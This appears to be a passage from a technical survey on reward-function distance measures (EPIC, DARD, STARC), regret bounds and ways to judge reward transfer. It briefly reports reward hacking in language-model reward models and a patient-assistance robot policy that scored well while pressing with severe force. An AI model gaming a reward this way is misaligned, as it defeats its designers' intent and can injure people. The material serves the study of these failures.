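EPIC's averages combine every state with every possible next state, including pairs that no action connects. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a ten-by-ten grid. If an agent could move from any cell to any cell, there would be at least 10,000 transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400.

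For a reward written as a formula, the extra transitions do no harm. A neural network, however, has learned nothing about them, and its outputs there can be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps EPIC's correlation but draws next states from a model of the dynamics:

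C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)].

A is a random action, S′ is the state it leads to from s, and S″ is the state it leads to from s′. The last term still includes some impossible transitions, because S″ follows from s′ rather than from S′, but they are much closer to real ones.

In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, a reward learned by regression produced a policy with a return of 82, and one learned from comparisons produced a policy with a return of 33. With coverage from random actions, EPIC placed the comparison reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.165, against 0.182 for regression). DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.050 for regression and 0.064 for comparisons, but the small gap gives little idea of how much worse the second policy would be. DARD did badly in the maze from Gleave and colleagues' experiment, where it gave a good regression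 reward a distance of 0.195 under random coverage. A single time step in that maze hardly changes the reward, so the distance mostly reflected noise. When Wulfe and colleagues made the steps five times longer, it fell to 0.016.

The objection to EPIC is only partly right when the goal is to predict transfer. Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that is correct on possible transitions and random on impossible ones. In a navigation task, EPIC gave this reward a distance of 0.64 from the true reward, although it trained an excellent policy, and they count this as an error. But if new dynamics made some of the impossible transitions possible, the large distance would have been a valid warning that the reward might not transfer. DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same, so using it to predict transfer requires a model of the target environment.

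### A distance with guarantees in both directions

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, sought a distance between reward functions that is small exactly when the possible harm from optimising one instead of the other is small. Their Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics remove differences due to S′-redistribution as well as those due to shaping.

1. Fix any policy π, such as choosing at random, and compute the value V(s) of following it from each state under the reward in question.
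2. Replace the reward for taking a in s with the average of R(s,a,s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over the next states the dynamics allow.
3. Divide the result by its size, so that scale doesn't matter.
4. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

In the three-state world, the random policy's value at S is 4.5 under the true reward. The second step gives 4.5 for going left, −4.5 for going right, and 0 everywhere else. The copying reward gives the same numbers, so the distance is 0. After the exits swap, the two signs reverse for the true reward but not for the copying reward, so the distance is 1.

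| Transition law | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| Exits swapped | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |

DARD and STARC describe each environment correctly here, but a distance of 0 in the source doesn't guarantee that the reward will work in the target. EPIC is less exact in both, but it gives some warning before anyone knows what will change. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing a STARC distance with the dynamics of the environment where the agent will act. This requires only samples of those dynamics, which an agent can collect by taking random actions.

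The upper guarantee covers more than the best policies. Suppose the learned reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then switching from π₁ to π₂ lowers the true return by at most

U × (best true return − worst true return) × d,

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for the environment. The lower guarantee is that for some such pair of policies the loss is at least a smaller constant times the same product. A distance of 0 therefore means that the two rewards rank all policies identically, and any other distance with both guarantees must agree with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC has no lower guarantee, and no distance that ignores the dynamics could have one for every environment, since regret is always zero where actions have no effect. A large STARC distance still doesn't prove that a trained agent will fail, because the two rewards may agree about the best policy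 and disagree about the rest.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random problems with 32 states. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.86 for STARC and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. They computed distance and regret under the same dynamics, so this tests the measure but not transfer. In a continuous robot-arm task, where they estimated distance by sampling, the estimate between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90 on a scale that runs to 2, when it should have been 0. The estimates still ranked five rewards correctly, but the error was too large to support a regret bound. Nyanhongo and colleagues add that computing V can take about as much computation as training a policy, which the comparison was meant to avoid.

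### Low average error and high regret

A simpler check is to compare the learned reward with the true one on held-out data and report the average error. This error can be very low even if the learned reward makes the agent fail the task and none of its values are unusually large. In the original six-cell maze, suppose that 99.9 per cent of the test data are the expert's steps and 0.1 per cent are steps spent staying in L3. If the learned reward is correct except that it also gives 1 for staying in L3, its average error is 0.001. But L3 is one move from the start and R2 is three, so an agent trained on this reward can get a return of 9 by moving to L3 and staying there, compared with 7.29 by going to R2. It therefore goes to L3 and gets a true return of 0.

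As in Tien and colleagues' experiments, training takes the agent to states that the data barely cover. A few lines of algebra show when a low error does guarantee low regret. Let ε be the average absolute error, and divide each policy's occupancy of a state-action pair by that pair's share of the test data. Let C be the largest such ratio for either the trained policy or the truly best one. The learned reward then misjudges the return of each policy by at most Cε. Since it ranks the trained policy at least as high as the best one,

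regret ≤ 2Cε.

In the example, the agent's occupancy of (L3, stay) is 9 and that pair makes up 0.001 of the data, so C is 9,000 and the bound is 18, well above anything the agent could lose. If the test data covered all 30 pairs equally, C would be at most 300. For the bound to keep regret below a tenth of 7.29, the average error would then have to be at most about 0.0012. That allows an error of 0.036 in any single pair if the others are exact.

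The guarantee therefore requires data that cover everything the trained policy might do, and an error small enough for the behavior that the data cover least. Under new dynamics, the relevant occupancies are those in the target environment. If the reward depends on the next state and the target environment allows a transition that is missing from the data, C is unbounded and no level of accuracy is enough for the guarantee.

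*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. Some reward models were accurate on text from a standard dataset but not on text generated by the model being trained. Training on their scores worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the scores rise while the true reward falls.

### When the true reward is unknown

Distance and error measures all require the true reward, which is almost never available outside benchmarks. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends distance measures for datasets that contain true rewards. A stand-in can replace the true reward if the distance between the two is bounded. For example, if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward in EPIC distance, a learned reward at 0.10 from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the true reward. But someone has to establish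 the 0.05 bound, and the stand-in may itself be wrong. On two benchmark tasks in which a simulated humanoid walks or crawls, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found nine learned policies that earned over 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward. Human raters judged all nine unnatural, and a scripted policy that hopped backwards earned about as much of the benchmark's reward.

Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards from different methods or datasets by the distance between them and trusting the larger groups more, since several methods produced similar rewards. However, agreement is weak evidence for transfer when all the methods used demonstrations from the same source. For example, two algorithms that both return the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities will agree perfectly and both fail to transfer. Disagreement is more informative, because if two rewards explain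 the demonstrations equally well but their STARC distance under the target's dynamics is near 1, at least one of them is badly wrong there.

A designer can also look for signs of poor transfer in the environments, before collecting any demonstrations. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, Villin and colleagues can use an environment's dynamics and a policy that acts at random to work out which reward changes would be detectable there. The designer can then check whether some change would matter in the target but in none of the source environments. This check flags the three-state world with swapped exits, but it can't determine whether the reward an algorithm has returned is one of the bad ones.

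Inspecting the canonical form of a learned reward may show whether it will transfer. The inspector can check whether the reward for an action changes when the action leads to a different state. In the three-state world, the canonical true reward for going left from S is 0.6 if the agent lands in G and −0.3 if it lands in D. The copying reward gives 5.85 in both cases, so it rewards the move regardless of the destination. Someone still has to judge whether the expert cared about the move. When the reward is a large network, no one can read off the whole function, so inspectors can only test chosen transitions.

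A person who can't write down the true reward can often say which of two attempts went better. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) evaluates rewards by how they rank whole trajectories, because training policies in its environments requires too many resources. It compares these rankings with those of a known reward, but human judgements could replace the known reward. CARD, one of the systems covered in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, similarly trains on a new reward only if that reward scores stored successes above stored failures.

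Trajectories for testing transfer should come from the target environment, and they can be drawn by hand. In the six-cell maze with the gap moved to the bottom, two paths are enough to show that a reward for repeating the expert's old actions won't transfer, because it ranks pushing against the wall above the detour that reaches R2. A reward that ranks both paths correctly could still rank a third path that nobody drew above them, as Mirage would.

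Training a policy finds such paths automatically, and it can be done outside the target environment. A designer can retrain on the learned reward in simulated variants of the source, chosen to distinguish between explanations that fit the demonstrations, for example by swapping two exits, moving a wall, or putting the goal where the expert never went. Someone then has to watch how the trained policy behaves, which works only if success is visible. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters watched videos of trained robots. The correlation between their judgements of success and the benchmark scores was 0.78 for simple arm tasks but only 0.36 for robots assisting a patient, where much depends on forces that a video doesn't show. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000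 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.
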